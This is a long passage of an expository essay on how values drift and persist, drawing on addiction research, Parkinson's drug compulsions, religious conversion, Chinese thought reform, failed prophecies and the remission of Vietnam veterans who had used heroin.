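Among the rats that got food, those that had already learned a first cue made 59 percent of their presses on the active lever, compared with 69 percent for those that had not, so blocking had occurred. Among the rats that got nicotine, the figures were 57 and 55 percent. But 55 percent is barely better than chance, so these rats had hardly learned about the second cue even when nothing should have blocked it. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

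Jaffe and his colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 91 percent of their presses for the first cue and 74 percent for the second, a drop that was not significant. The corresponding rats in the food group showed a significant drop, from 92 to 66 percent. With only seven animals, a test can easily miss a real drop. The result is consistent with Redish's suggestion about a vulnerable minority but is weak evidence for it. Jaffe and his colleagues also argued that cocaine was a poor test because, unlike nicotine, it does not make dopamine cells fire in bursts. That defence fits poorly with Redish's model, which he built on assumptions about cocaine.

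In his model, a drug's appeal also has to build up dose by dose. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues instead made "wanting" depend on both what an animal has learned and the state of its brain when it meets a cue. In their model, stress, hunger or a drug can make a familiar cue more attractive at once, before the animal has learned anything new.

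### Compulsions caused by Parkinson's drugs

Some patients with Parkinson's disease develop strong new urges after a change of medication. Doctors treat the disease with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. People with untreated Parkinson's are less likely than others to misuse drugs or gamble compulsively. But some who take agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex in ways they cannot control.

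In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They found compulsive buying in 5.7 percent, gambling in 5.0 percent, binge eating in 4.3 percent and compulsive sexual behaviour in 3.5 percent. At least one of these problems affected 17.1 percent of the patients on agonists and 6.9 percent of the others. In 2018 Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues reported higher figures from a study that followed 411 French patients. Within five years, about 52 percent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed at least one such problem, compared with about 12 percent of those who never had. Robinson and Berridge put the proportion at up to 45 percent. The figures differ partly because a survey counts people who have a problem at the time, while a long study counts everyone who develops one during the study.

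The doctors in these studies did not assign the drugs at random, and they tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to gambling, so it matters whether the compulsions end when patients stop taking the drugs. In Corvol's study they gradually cleared up after patients came off agonists. An earlier follow-up by Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues found that 10 of 12 patients who had stopped or greatly reduced their agonist no longer had a disorder. But stopping can be hard. Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg reported in 2010 that 5 of 26 patients who reduced their dose suffered anxiety, low mood and cravings like those of cocaine withdrawal. All five had developed compulsions on the drug.

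Other patients crave the medication itself. They take far more levodopa than their doctor prescribed, and some visit several neurologists to get it. They do not report liking it more than other patients do. In one scanning study, levodopa released more dopamine in patients with compulsions than in other patients when both groups looked at pictures related to those compulsions.

A change in brain chemistry was enough to make a retired teacher gamble away her savings on slot machines, though she had heard no argument for gambling and joined no group of gamblers. If she loses interest once she stops taking the tablets that caused the change, her case is not value drift, which has to last. She may have valued her savings and her marriage all along. Or she may have sincerely thought for some months that gambling was a good way to live, and the symptom surveys cannot rule this out because they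 included no question about it.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

Such surveys leave out a distinction that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He imagined two people with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and sides with his wish to abstain. When he takes the drug, he feels moved by a force other than his own will. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to restore it if it began to fade. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who has the same conflicting desires as the unwilling addict but does not care which one he acts on.

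Only the willing addict has come to value the drug, meaning that he would stand by his desire for it on reflection. If his earlier self would have been appalled, his values have drifted. The unwilling addict keeps his values, but his urge to take the drug overrides them. This is the reverse of what happened at Józefów, where the men overrode their feelings of distress and killed.

Surveys suggest that many smokers are unwilling addicts. In 2015, 68 percent of adult smokers in the United States told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that they wanted to stop completely, and 55 percent had tried to in the past year. The attempts are stronger evidence than the stated wishes, because trying to quit takes effort, while people may say they want to quit because it is the respectable answer. By contrast, American household surveys regularly find that about 95 percent of people with a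 drug or alcohol disorder who get no treatment do not think they need any. Some of them are willing addicts, but others have mild problems, deny that they have lost control, or hope to stop without a doctor.

In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013), Richard Holton and Kent Berridge argue that addictive desires are unusual because they do not respond to what a person learns. Someone who finds a restaurant's food dull normally loses the desire to eat there. An addict can learn that he no longer enjoys a drug, and judge that it is ruining him, yet still want it as strongly as ever. Holton and Berridge think people can resist this desire by making resolutions and avoiding reminders of the drug, but that doing so takes effort over a long time.

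The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that addicts usually change their judgement before they take the drug, rather than acting against it at that moment. A man may decide in the morning not to drink, conclude by evening that one drink would do no harm or that he can stop tomorrow, and regret drinking the next morning. Levy first explained such shifts by ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. The evidence for that theory has since weakened, and when 23 laboratories tried to replicate a standard experiment in 2016, they found almost no effect. Levy later suggested that a drug cue triggers a false prediction error, which the brain treats as evidence that taking the drug would be better than the person had believed.

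A simple calculation shows that a preference can reverse without any underlying change in what someone cares about. Animals and people discount delayed rewards, and their choices fit the formula

present value = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1 per day, a drug is worth 6, and the benefit of abstaining is worth 10 but arrives two days later. A week in advance, the drug is worth 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and abstaining is worth 10 ÷ 10 = 1, so the person plans to abstain. When the drug is in front of him, it is worth 6 and abstaining is worth 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3, so he takes it. Neither the two rewards nor his impatience has changed. According to Redish, addicts discount the future particularly fast.

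If Levy is right, an addict's values are less stable than Frankfurt's unwilling addict suggests, because each evening he briefly endorses taking the drug. But he returns to his old view by morning, so his values fluctuate without any lasting change. It may also be hard to say which values he would stand by on reflection, since that depends on whether he reflects in the evening or the morning.

### Addiction as a choice

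The psychologist Gene Heyman argues in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that addicts still respond to good and bad consequences, and that most of them eventually give up drugs, often without treatment. Good evidence supports the first claim. When researchers offer cocaine users a choice between cocaine and money, the users take less cocaine as the sum goes up. Clinics use the same principle when they give patients vouchers for passing drug tests. These incentives would not work if taking drugs were involuntary in the way that being carried along by the wind is.

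In *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012), the philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that many addicts have reasons to take drugs. Those who are poor, lonely or mentally ill may use drugs to relieve suffering, and may expect little from life without them. Such a person may value his health and his family's trust but see no prospect of either. His choice of heroin then reflects his circumstances more than any change in his values, and he might choose differently if he had a home and someone to share it with.

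Robinson and Berridge agree that addicts make choices, but say that a strong enough urge can distort the choice itself. They compare it to starvation. A starving man can turn down food for a while, but he dreams about it and cannot take his eyes off it. An addict also has to resist again and again. If he has a 99 percent chance of resisting each urge, and the urges are independent, his chance of resisting 100 in a row is only 37 percent. This makes it easier to reconcile the view that addicts choose with the view that urges distort their choices, because an addict may be able to refuse each time and still be unlikely to refuse every time.

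A newer proposal concerns frustration, which normally makes people give up when a goal becomes too hard to reach. Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, suggest that some addicts feel as frustrated as anyone else when a dealer disappears or the price goes up, but that the feeling no longer reduces their motivation. This would be an exact case of a feeling that arises but fails to outweigh a rival motive. They say that nobody has tested the idea directly in people with addictions. Their indirect evidence could equally reflect very strong motivation. For example, they cite the roughly 30 percent of property offenders in American state prisons who said they had offended to get money for drugs.

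### Company against drugs

Attachment to other people is supposed to help hold values in place. Experiments on animals suggest that it can still compete with a drug if company is available at the right moment, even though addicts often lose their friends and families. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues trained rats to press one lever for methamphetamine or heroin and another to open a door to a second rat for a minute. Given the choice, the rats almost always chose company. This was true of males and females, rats that had lived alone or with others, and even rats that scored high on a scale of addiction-like behaviour. Rats that had abstained by choosing company also did not show the increase in craving that usually follows weeks without methamphetamine.

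The rat's preference for the meeting weakened when the researchers delayed it or shocked the rat for choosing it. Many human addicts may be closer to that situation. A dose works within seconds or minutes, but a sister whose brother has lied to her for years may need months before she is glad to see him.

*Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction against Reacquisition/Reexpression* describes a related experiment with mice that had learned to prefer a compartment where they received cocaine. Four 15-minute sessions with another mouse in a different compartment reversed this preference and kept it from returning when the mice were exposed to cocaine again. But four more cocaine sessions brought it back. The mice came to prefer whichever reward they had experienced enough of recently.

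Rats often choose sweetened water over cocaine, although they will press a lever many more times for cocaine than for the water when only one is available. Redish thinks the two tests engage different decision-making systems, which value cocaine differently. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers a simpler explanation, that cocaine is a stimulant and makes rats press more. When the experimenters made 23 rats wait ten minutes after each dose for the stimulation to wear off, the rats worked no harder for cocaine than other rats did for sweetened water. How hard an animal works for a drug can therefore exaggerate how much it prefers the drug. A minority of rats still chose cocaine, and they tended to be the ones that would cross an electrified floor to get it.

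A rat presumably cannot wish for different desires, so none of these animals is a willing or an unwilling addict. But the experiments do show that the appeal of company can survive heavy drug use, as it would have to for attachment to help anyone out of addiction.

### Mothers and infants

Parental love ought to be among the strongest attachments, and it relies on some of the same reward circuits that drugs act on. In 2011 Nicole Landi and colleagues scanned the brains of recent mothers as they looked at pictures of unfamiliar babies' faces and listened to unfamiliar babies crying. Mothers who used addictive substances showed less activity than other mothers in several regions involved in emotion and control, including the amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex.

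In 2017 Sohye Kim and colleagues showed 36 mothers in residential treatment pictures of their own six-month-old babies and of unfamiliar babies. When the women saw their own baby smiling, activity fell in the ventral striatum and other reward regions, where earlier studies of mothers without addictions had found an increase. The researchers did not scan a comparison group. Many women with addictions have also suffered depression or childhood abuse, which can affect how a mother responds to her baby, so the drugs may not have caused the difference.

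If the drugs did cause it, they weakened the feeling itself, and a mother who feels less when her baby smiles has less to help her resist the craving. But she doesn't necessarily value her child less. A parent with severe depression may feel very little for her baby and still get up in the night because she believes the baby matters.

Women's behavior during pregnancy is more direct evidence of what they care about. Ariadna Forray and colleagues (2015) followed 152 women who had used alcohol, tobacco, cannabis or cocaine and were in a trial of treatment during pregnancy. Before the birth, 83 percent gave up at least one substance. The proportion who quit was 96 percent for alcohol and 73 percent for cocaine, but only 32 percent for cigarettes. Concern for the baby was probably a major reason, although the women were also receiving help, and pregnant women who use drugs may fear losing custody.

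Among the women who were abstinent in the last month of pregnancy, 80 percent went back to at least one substance after the birth. A woman could love her baby as much as before and still see less reason to abstain, because a glass of wine or a cigarette no longer reached the child through her blood. She was also short of sleep, and she now needed a reason to abstain indefinitely rather than until the birth.

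## What conversion changes and what it leaves alone

In the 1880s Samuel Hadley, a homeless alcoholic who had pawned everything he owned for drink, knelt in a New York mission hall and asked God to save him. He said he never wanted whiskey again. He spent the rest of his life working with other alcoholics, and his story also helped promote that work. The American psychologist William James used it in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902) as an example of conversion, a marked change of religious or ideological commitment. If the story is true, Hadley's conversion ended a craving that many addicts fight for years.

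### James on sudden conversion

James defined conversion as a process, "gradual or sudden", by which a divided and unhappy self becomes unified through a firmer hold on religious realities. He called the group of ideas a man devotes himself to and works from the "habitual centre of his personal energy". Other ideas do not move him, even if he accepts them. In a conversion, religious ideas move from the edge of his mind to the centre.

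James adopted his student Edwin Starbuck's distinction between volitional conversion, in which a person deliberately builds new habits, and self-surrender, in which the person stops trying and the change seems to happen to them. James thought that a sudden conversion often completes a change already under way outside the person's awareness, and that guilt, fear, love and other strong emotions can trigger the conversion. If he was right, feeling can change a person's values as well as hold them in place.

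James's only figures on how long conversions last came from a hundred evangelical church members. Of these, 93 percent of the women and 77 percent of the men had backslid, but only six people had changed their faith. For most, backsliding meant that their enthusiasm came and went while their commitment lasted. But because the sample was drawn from church members, it probably missed people who had left the church altogether.

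### Traits and values

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* (Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo, 1999) reviewed the research on converts and concluded that conversion has little effect on these traits. A shy, anxious man who finds God is likely to stay shy and anxious, but his goals, his sense of who he is and his idea of what life is for can change profoundly.

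Much of the older research compared converts with other people or asked converts what they used to be like. *Personality change following religious conversion* (2011), for example, had 60 Slovak converts rate themselves as they were now and as they remembered being before they converted. A convert who believes God has remade him will probably remember his old self as worse than he seemed to his friends, so it is better to measure people before anyone knows who will convert.

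Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2017), in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, followed 455 non-Christians, of whom 46 became Christians within three years. They compared the converts with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who remained non-believers. The converts' personalities did not change, but their symptoms of stress and anxiety and several of their values did. With only 46 converts, the study could have missed small changes in personality. Hui told PsyPost that the results might not hold for other religions, or for people who join a cult or become atheists.

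Data from 3,248 Chinese participants give a better idea of which values change. Over about three years, Christians came to care more about tradition, and less about self-direction, pleasure and security, relative to non-believers. Benevolence, which means care for the people one is close to, was also among the ten values measured, but it did not shift. However, most of these Christians were not new converts, and people can rate benevolence as highly as before while changing their minds about who deserves it.

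Larger studies have found some changes in personality. In *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (2023), Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues followed 181 people who joined a religion and 450 who left one. The converts became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable around the time they joined, which the researchers had not expected. Patheos, a website about religion, describes research that found increases in conscientiousness, neuroticism, and honesty and humility after conversion. Both results suggest that converts become a little more anxious, but the results otherwise have little in common.

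The order of events in their study is more informative. As people approached conversion, they prayed more and went to more services, but their belief in God did not increase. The recruits who made friends in a group before they accepted its doctrine followed a similar order. Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, concluded that beliefs and values may also begin to change long before a person leaves a faith. A conversion that looks sudden to others may have begun well before the person announced it.

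### Sudden personal change

The psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca interviewed 55 people who said their lives had changed suddenly and permanently, whether or not religion was involved. They called this "quantum change". Some of the people had a sudden insight, while others felt that something greater than themselves had acted on them.

Participants ranked 50 values by how important each was to them before and after the experience. According to the Red Deer Advocate's *Life enjoys taking us by surprise*, the men ranked wealth first before the change, followed by adventure, achievement, pleasure and the respect of others. Afterwards their top three were spirituality, personal peace and family. The women ranked family first before the change and personal growth first afterwards. Spirituality & Health's *Anatomy of a Quantum Change* (2012) reports that spirituality had been in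 the bottom third for both sexes and rose to third place among the women. The article describes this as turning a person's values upside down, although family remained high on both lists.

The "before" ranking came from memory, often many years after the event, so it shares the weakness of the Slovak converts' ratings. Nobody had asked these men at the time whether they cared most about money. The participants were also volunteers who already believed they had changed for the better, so the study cannot show how often sudden experiences have such effects. Miller, in *Featured Research*, says he and C'de Baca designed it only to describe the phenomenon.

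A sincere conversion can leave a cruel practice untouched for decades. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", dated his conversion to a storm at sea in 1748. He then captained slave ships, and later recalled that he had felt no scruple about the trade at the time. He left the sea in 1754 because of illness, and did not publish his attack on the slave trade until 1788, when he wrote that his heart shuddered at it. His new faith had not made him feel for the people in the hold, and he recorded his horror only after he had come to see the trade differently.

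### Thought reform in China

Newton chose his faith freely, whereas in the early 1950s the Chinese Communists tried to change people's convictions by force, in a programme they called thought reform. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people who had been through it and come to Hong Kong: 25 Westerners, most of whom had been in prison, and 15 Chinese intellectuals. He published his findings in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961).

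One of them was a French doctor, whom Lifton calls Dr Vincent. Police locked him in a cell with eight Chinese prisoners, who kept shouting at him to confess that he was a spy. Interrogators questioned him at night and his cellmates kept him awake by day. He wore chains on his ankles and handcuffs behind his back, so he had to eat without his hands. Within days he was making up stories about spying to satisfy his accusers. Once he began to cooperate, his jailers removed the chains and let him sleep. He then spent most of three years in group study, where prisoners criticised one another and learned to describe their former lives in Communist terms.

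The interrogators used feelings that might otherwise have helped a prisoner hold on to his values. Exhaustion and pain made him want to please them, and isolation made him value any kindness they showed. They also used his guilt, which sometimes had a real basis. A foreigner who had lived comfortably among poor Chinese could come to accept that he had exploited them, though he had never spied on anyone.

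Many of the Westerners were confused and frightened when they reached Hong Kong, and some defended their captors. But Lifton concluded that the programme had largely failed to win Westerners over to Communism. Very few were still convinced some years later. The results for the Chinese intellectuals are harder to interpret because they had fled to Hong Kong. People the programme had convinced had little reason to leave China, so Lifton had little chance of meeting them.

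### Prisoners of the Korean War

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American soldiers in 1953 as they came home from Chinese-run prison camps in North Korea. The Chinese had separated officers from their men, planted informers and held back letters from home that might have raised morale. Prisoners sat through long lectures and discussed them in groups. Their captors started with small demands, such as copying a harmless statement, and then asked for more. A man who wrote a petition for peace might get extra food or cigarettes. Schein argued that the informers did the most damage, because prisoners stopped trusting one another and had nobody to check their doubts with.

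After the Korean War, about 4,400 American prisoners came home and 21, or roughly one in 200, refused to. Probably even fewer had converted, since some of the 21 had informed on other prisoners and feared a court martial. Clarence Adams, a black soldier from Memphis, said he expected a better life in China than in a segregated American city. Most of the 21 eventually left China.

Collaboration was much more common than conversion. An army study classed about 15 percent of the returned prisoners as serious collaborators and 5 percent as consistent resisters. The rest mostly tried to stay out of trouble. A prisoner could sign a petition to get cigarettes without believing what it said, much as Milgram's participants pressed switches without wanting to hurt anyone.

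Far more Chinese prisoners than Americans refused to go home. Of about 21,000 Chinese in United Nations camps, over 14,000 went to Taiwan instead. Many had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists took it over, and some hated Communism. But anti-Communist prisoners ran many of the compounds, where they beat men who wanted to return and tattooed slogans on them. Refusing to go home is therefore a poor measure of belief for both the Americans and the Chinese.

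### The dispute over "brainwashing"

The American journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950. By the 1970s, parents and former members were applying it to high-demand groups that did not imprison anyone. The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer, who had studied returned prisoners from Korea, testified in court that such groups could overwhelm a person's judgement without locking him up. She thought deception, dependence and control over a recruit's surroundings could take the place of physical confinement, and might work better because the recruit would not know there was anything to resist.

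Sociologists such as James Richardson and Eileen Barker objected that the prison studies did not support the claim that religious groups brainwashed their recruits. Years of confinement and threats had produced compliance but few lasting converts, so a weekend of lectures and singing was unlikely to do more. Nine in ten of the guests Barker followed did not join, which is hard to explain if the techniques were irresistible. Richardson also thought that the word "brainwashing" gave parents an excuse for kidnapping adult children whose religion they disliked.

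In 1987 the American Psychological Association rejected a report on deceptive persuasion by a task force that Singer chaired, because the report lacked scientific rigour. It said it did not have enough information to take a position on the question. Three years later a federal court in California refused to admit her testimony on the subject.

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki replied that the critics were attacking the wrong claim. He accepted that most people join such groups for ordinary reasons, but proposed that brainwashing explains why some members find it so hard to leave. On his account, the group wears down a member's former identity, which makes leaving more painful than staying. Figures on how many guests join cannot refute this claim. Nor can the fact that most members leave within a few years, because Zablocki applied it only to a committed minority. But the claim is hard to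 test, since members who stay out of conviction or affection will also find it painful to leave.

The prison studies show that captors can make almost anyone say things he does not believe, and can disorientate some people for months. But they provide little evidence that any technique can reliably instil new values that last after the pressure ends.

### When the flying saucers did not come

People can also abandon a creed when its predictions fail, although the most famous research on this appears to show the opposite. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

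*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) claimed that the group had hardly tried to recruit anyone before the date. When no saucer came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The three psychologists wrote that committed members then believed more firmly than ever and began to seek publicity. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. A person who has given up a great deal for a belief can relieve this discomfort by persuading others that he was right.

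Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with magazines of the time and with Festinger's newly unsealed papers at the University of Michigan. The evidence is strongest on recruitment. Martin's chief follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, promoted her messages in a UFO magazine in May 1954. His August announcement went to more than fifty recipients. According to the book, none of them seemed to have published it, but one magazine printed it in September. The researchers' own notes describe "real proselytizing" of five teenage visitors before the flood was due.

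The notes also show that the researchers influenced the group. Martin called Riecken "the favorite son of the Most God", and he thought he could have taken over the movement. Another observer faked messages from aliens. After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken ridiculed Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him outside and said that he himself had burned every bridge and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back in and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin then brightened and started writing the message about the light.

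Kelly concludes that Riecken drove these events. He certainly affected them, but Martin had offered one explanation before he left, so she might well have found another without him. Although Riecken prompted Laughead's speech, it still shows that what Laughead had given up for the creed had become a reason to keep it. Loss and the fear of humiliation can keep people committed to a new belief, just as older attachments may keep them committed to an old one.

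Kelly's claim that the group quickly abandoned its beliefs is only partly right. The group did break up, but Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected saucers to pick anyone up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly counts Martin's remark as recanting, but it sounds more like a face-saving revision. Martin went on channelling messages from aliens for the rest of her life. Her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. She may have stopped believing it or found it embarrassing.

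The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly concentrates too much on recruitment and too little on how the believers' commitment to UFOs deepened. Kelly answers in his paper that the three psychologists had made a claim about a particular prophecy, and that people in these circles believed in aliens before they met Martin. If Kelly is right, belief in the prophecy collapsed within months, but the outlook that had made it believable survived. Kelly goes too far in saying that only intentional misrepresentation can explain the notes. They show that the researchers had evidence against their story, but people with a favourite theory can overlook such evidence without meaning to deceive anyone.

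The theory of cognitive dissonance does not depend on this one case. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a repost of a defence by two researchers in the field, argues that the theory never predicted that belief would always grow stronger or that the effect would last. It cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God, and those who believed the article reported stronger faith afterwards. It also concedes that when many laboratories repeated a standard experiment in 2024, people changed their attitudes to fit an essay they had written, but did so whether or not they were meant to feel free to refuse. The theory predicts a larger change when people feel free, but the defence replies that even the participants who were supposed to have little choice had felt fairly free.

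Researchers also disagree about how often groups survive a failed prophecy. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed later studies and concluded that many do. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that such reviews suffer from survivorship bias, because scholars study the groups that last but rarely hear of those that fall apart. He found that, of five supposed survivors in one influential review, two had disintegrated at once and another had lost many members.

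Kelly overstates his case in at least one instance, a Pentecostal group that he cites as an example of conviction that did not last. The group's members spent 42 days in underground shelters, waiting for a nuclear war. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported in 1962 that the members came out with their faith intact but made no effort to convert anyone.

### Whose standards should judge the change

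Whether a conversion lasts is a different question from whether it was for the better. The philosopher L.A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences make the second question unusually hard to answer in advance, because they teach a person something he could not have learned any other way and also change what he cares about. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it, but they are vampires now, and you cannot know what it is like until you are one. Paul thinks having a child is similar, and religious conversion may be too.

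Suppose that a man can rate two lives from 0 to 10, once as he is now and once as he would be after converting:

| | Rating before conversion | Rating after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Life without the faith | 7 | 3 |
| Life with the faith | 2 | 9 |

By his present standards he should stay as he is, but by the standards he would have afterwards he should convert. Paul adds that the potential convert does not know the figures in the right-hand column, because he cannot imagine life as a convert well enough to rate it. She suggests that he can still choose rationally by asking whether he wants to discover who he would become, rather than which life he would enjoy more.

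Other philosophers think she makes the problem too hard. A man who cannot imagine a life of prayer can still ask how people like him have fared, as a patient does before an operation. This would help him estimate the missing figures but would not resolve the conflict between them. Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to both selves. If *w* is the weight for the present self, conversion is worth 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), while staying is worth 7 because the man's standards do not change. With equal weights, conversion scores 5.5 and he should stay. He should convert only if his present self gets less than about 29 percent of the weight. The formula does not determine what the weight should be, and it assumes that a 7 from one self means the same as a 7 from the other.

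Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects that people rarely jump from one set of values to another. Someone who takes up classical music may sit through concerts for months because he suspects there is something in them he cannot yet hear. He already partly endorses the values he is moving towards. The converts who prayed more before they believed more may have been moving towards belief in the same way, although some may only have wanted to be with their friends.

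Paul's argument weakens two common ways of judging a conversion. A convert's happiness with his new life does not show that the change was an improvement, because he is judging by standards that the conversion gave him. His earlier self's horror shows only that his values have drifted, not that the change was a loss. To call the change better or worse, we need other grounds, such as whether the new beliefs are true or how he now treats people. How he came to change matters too. Dr Vincent's approval of his captors would have counted for little even if it had lasted, because they had chained him until he agreed with them.

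C.P. Ellis is an example of conversion away from a violent cause. A poor white man in Durham, North Carolina, he had joined the Ku Klux Klan and become its local leader. In 1971 he agreed to chair ten days of public meetings on school desegregation with Ann Atwater, a black activist. They hated each other. Ellis later told the interviewer Studs Terkel that as they talked, they discovered that teachers were mocking both of them in front of their children, Ellis for being a Klansman and Atwater for working with him. He began to think that poor white and poor black families had the same problems, and on the last night he tore up his Klan card in public. He went on to work for a trade union with many black members.

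Ellis told this story years later, when he had reason to make it neat. If it is accurate, his feeling for Atwater went through all four steps: it arose as they talked, he took it as a reason to reconsider, it outweighed his loyalty to his friends, and it helped to overturn the principle he had organised his life around. In 1970, when he was a Klan leader, Ellis would have regarded the man he became as a traitor. The change therefore counts as value drift, although few people outside the Klan would say his values got worse.

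## What happens when the drug, the group or the war is gone

C.P. Ellis turned against the Klan while still living among his old friends in the town where he had led it. Other people change back only after they have left the war, the group or the place where they took drugs. If a person's feelings preserve his old values while he acts against them, he should return to those values once the pressure ends. This is hard to test because a soldier who comes home leaves behind his officers, his comrades and the fear of being shot, and losing any of these could explain why he behaves differently.

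### Heroin in Vietnam

In 1971 two US congressmen came back from Vietnam claiming that 10 to 15 percent of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Nixon feared that soldiers would bring the habit home, so the army began testing their urine before they left. Men who tested positive had to stay about two more weeks to get off the drug. The sociologist Lee Robins then traced a random sample of about 450 enlisted men who had returned that September, and about 450 others who had tested positive. Her team interviewed 95 percent of them 8 to 12 months after their return, and checked their answers against new urine samples and army records.

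*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) summarises Robins' findings from a random sample of the veterans. In Vietnam, 34 percent of the men had used heroin, and about 20 percent had taken opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After their return, 10 percent used heroin at least once, but just under 1 percent became addicted again, or about one in twenty of those who had been addicted in Vietnam. Robins later interviewed some of the veterans again. *Vietnam Veterans Three Years After Vietnam* (Robins, Helzer and colleagues, 1998) reports that about half of the formerly addicted men had used heroin since coming home, but only one in eight had become addicted again.

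At the time, more than 90 percent of heroin addicts treated in the United States relapsed within a year, and some people suspected a cover-up. A more serious objection is that the soldiers were lighter users than most American addicts. Two-thirds of those who took heroin smoked it in cigarettes and only 9 percent injected it. Most did not use it every day, and most had used it for less than a year.

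Some critics concluded that the soldiers had never been addicted. Heyman (2013), in *Quitting Drugs*, replies that if recovering proves someone was never an addict, no evidence could show that addicts recover. Robinson and Berridge offer a testable version of the objection. They suggest that many people who stop on their own never developed the lasting sensitivity to drug cues that their theory describes, but nobody measured this sensitivity in the soldiers.

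The men's surroundings had also changed in almost every way. In Vietnam, six dollars bought a day's supply of nearly pure heroin. At home, a twenty-dollar bag was about 10 percent pure, so injecting was the only efficient way to use it. The soldiers had taken heroin both to get high and to cope with boredom, homesickness and bad sleep. Most said heroin was easy to find where they lived, so lack of supply doesn't explain why they stayed away from it. They said they feared addiction, damage to their health and arrest, and that their friends and families strongly disapproved.

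A man's attachment to his family should help bring him back to his old values, but family disapproval returned at the same time as the high prices and the police. The men's use of other drugs suggests that disapproval was only part of the reason. They went on using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at much the same rates as in Vietnam, and they drank more. According to Hall and Weier, over a third of them had serious trouble with alcohol three years later, particularly those who had taken heroin in Vietnam. They seem to have gone back to whatever was cheap and acceptable at home, even when it was bad for them.

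Addicts who return to the place where they took drugs do much worse. *Tracking Study on the Relapse and Aftercare Effect of Drug Patients* followed 510 people in China after their release from months of compulsory detoxification. Nearly half relapsed, 74 percent of them within a week. The relapse rate was 27 percent among people who received aftercare and 57 percent among those who did not.

### How many addicts stop

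Most addicts never move far from their dealer, but surveys suggest that the majority eventually stop. The best-known figures come from a survey of about 43,000 Americans in 2001 and 2002. Lopez-Quintero, Hasin and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of remission*, used it to estimate how long people remained dependent on each drug. They counted people as in remission if they had once met the criteria for dependence but had not met them for at least a year.

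Heyman found that a simple formula fits these data well:

share in remission after Y years = A × (1 − e^(−rY))

Here A is the share of users who will ever stop, and r is roughly the proportion of the remaining users who stop each year. For cocaine, A is 0.98 and r is 0.17. After four years the formula gives 0.98 × (1 − e^(−0.68)), or about 48 percent. The last column of the table comes from Heyman's other 2013 article, *Addiction and Choice*.

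| Drug | Half had stopped after | Two-thirds had stopped after | Still dependent later in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 7 years | About 5%, well into their 40s |
| Cannabis | 6 years | – | About 8%, well into their 50s |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 27 years | More than 15%, well into their 60s |
| Cigarettes | 30 years | 49 years | – |

The rate r hardly changes with time, so someone who has been dependent on cocaine for ten years is about as likely to stop in the next year as someone who has been dependent for one. Heyman infers that the changes drugs cause in the brain do not make it harder to quit. That doesn't quite follow, because quitting might become harder with every year of use while the reasons to quit become stronger, as a user's health fails and his children get older. These two effects could cancel out.

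Circumstances clearly affect how quickly people give up a drug. People take longest to give up the two legal drugs, nicotine and alcohol. Black Americans dependent on cocaine stopped at about half the rate of white Americans who were also dependent on it, a difference that is hard to attribute to the drug itself.

These figures are much more hopeful than those from treatment. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* reports that in 1943 only 13 percent of voluntary patients at the federal hospital for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, were abstinent six months after they left. Patients on probation or parole did better, at 27 and 31 percent, perhaps because they could go to prison if they relapsed. Heyman argues that the treatment figures are worse because people in treatment are more likely to have other psychiatric disorders, and because the early studies were mostly of men with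 long arrest records and little work. Studies of patients therefore describe the addicts who find it hardest to stop.

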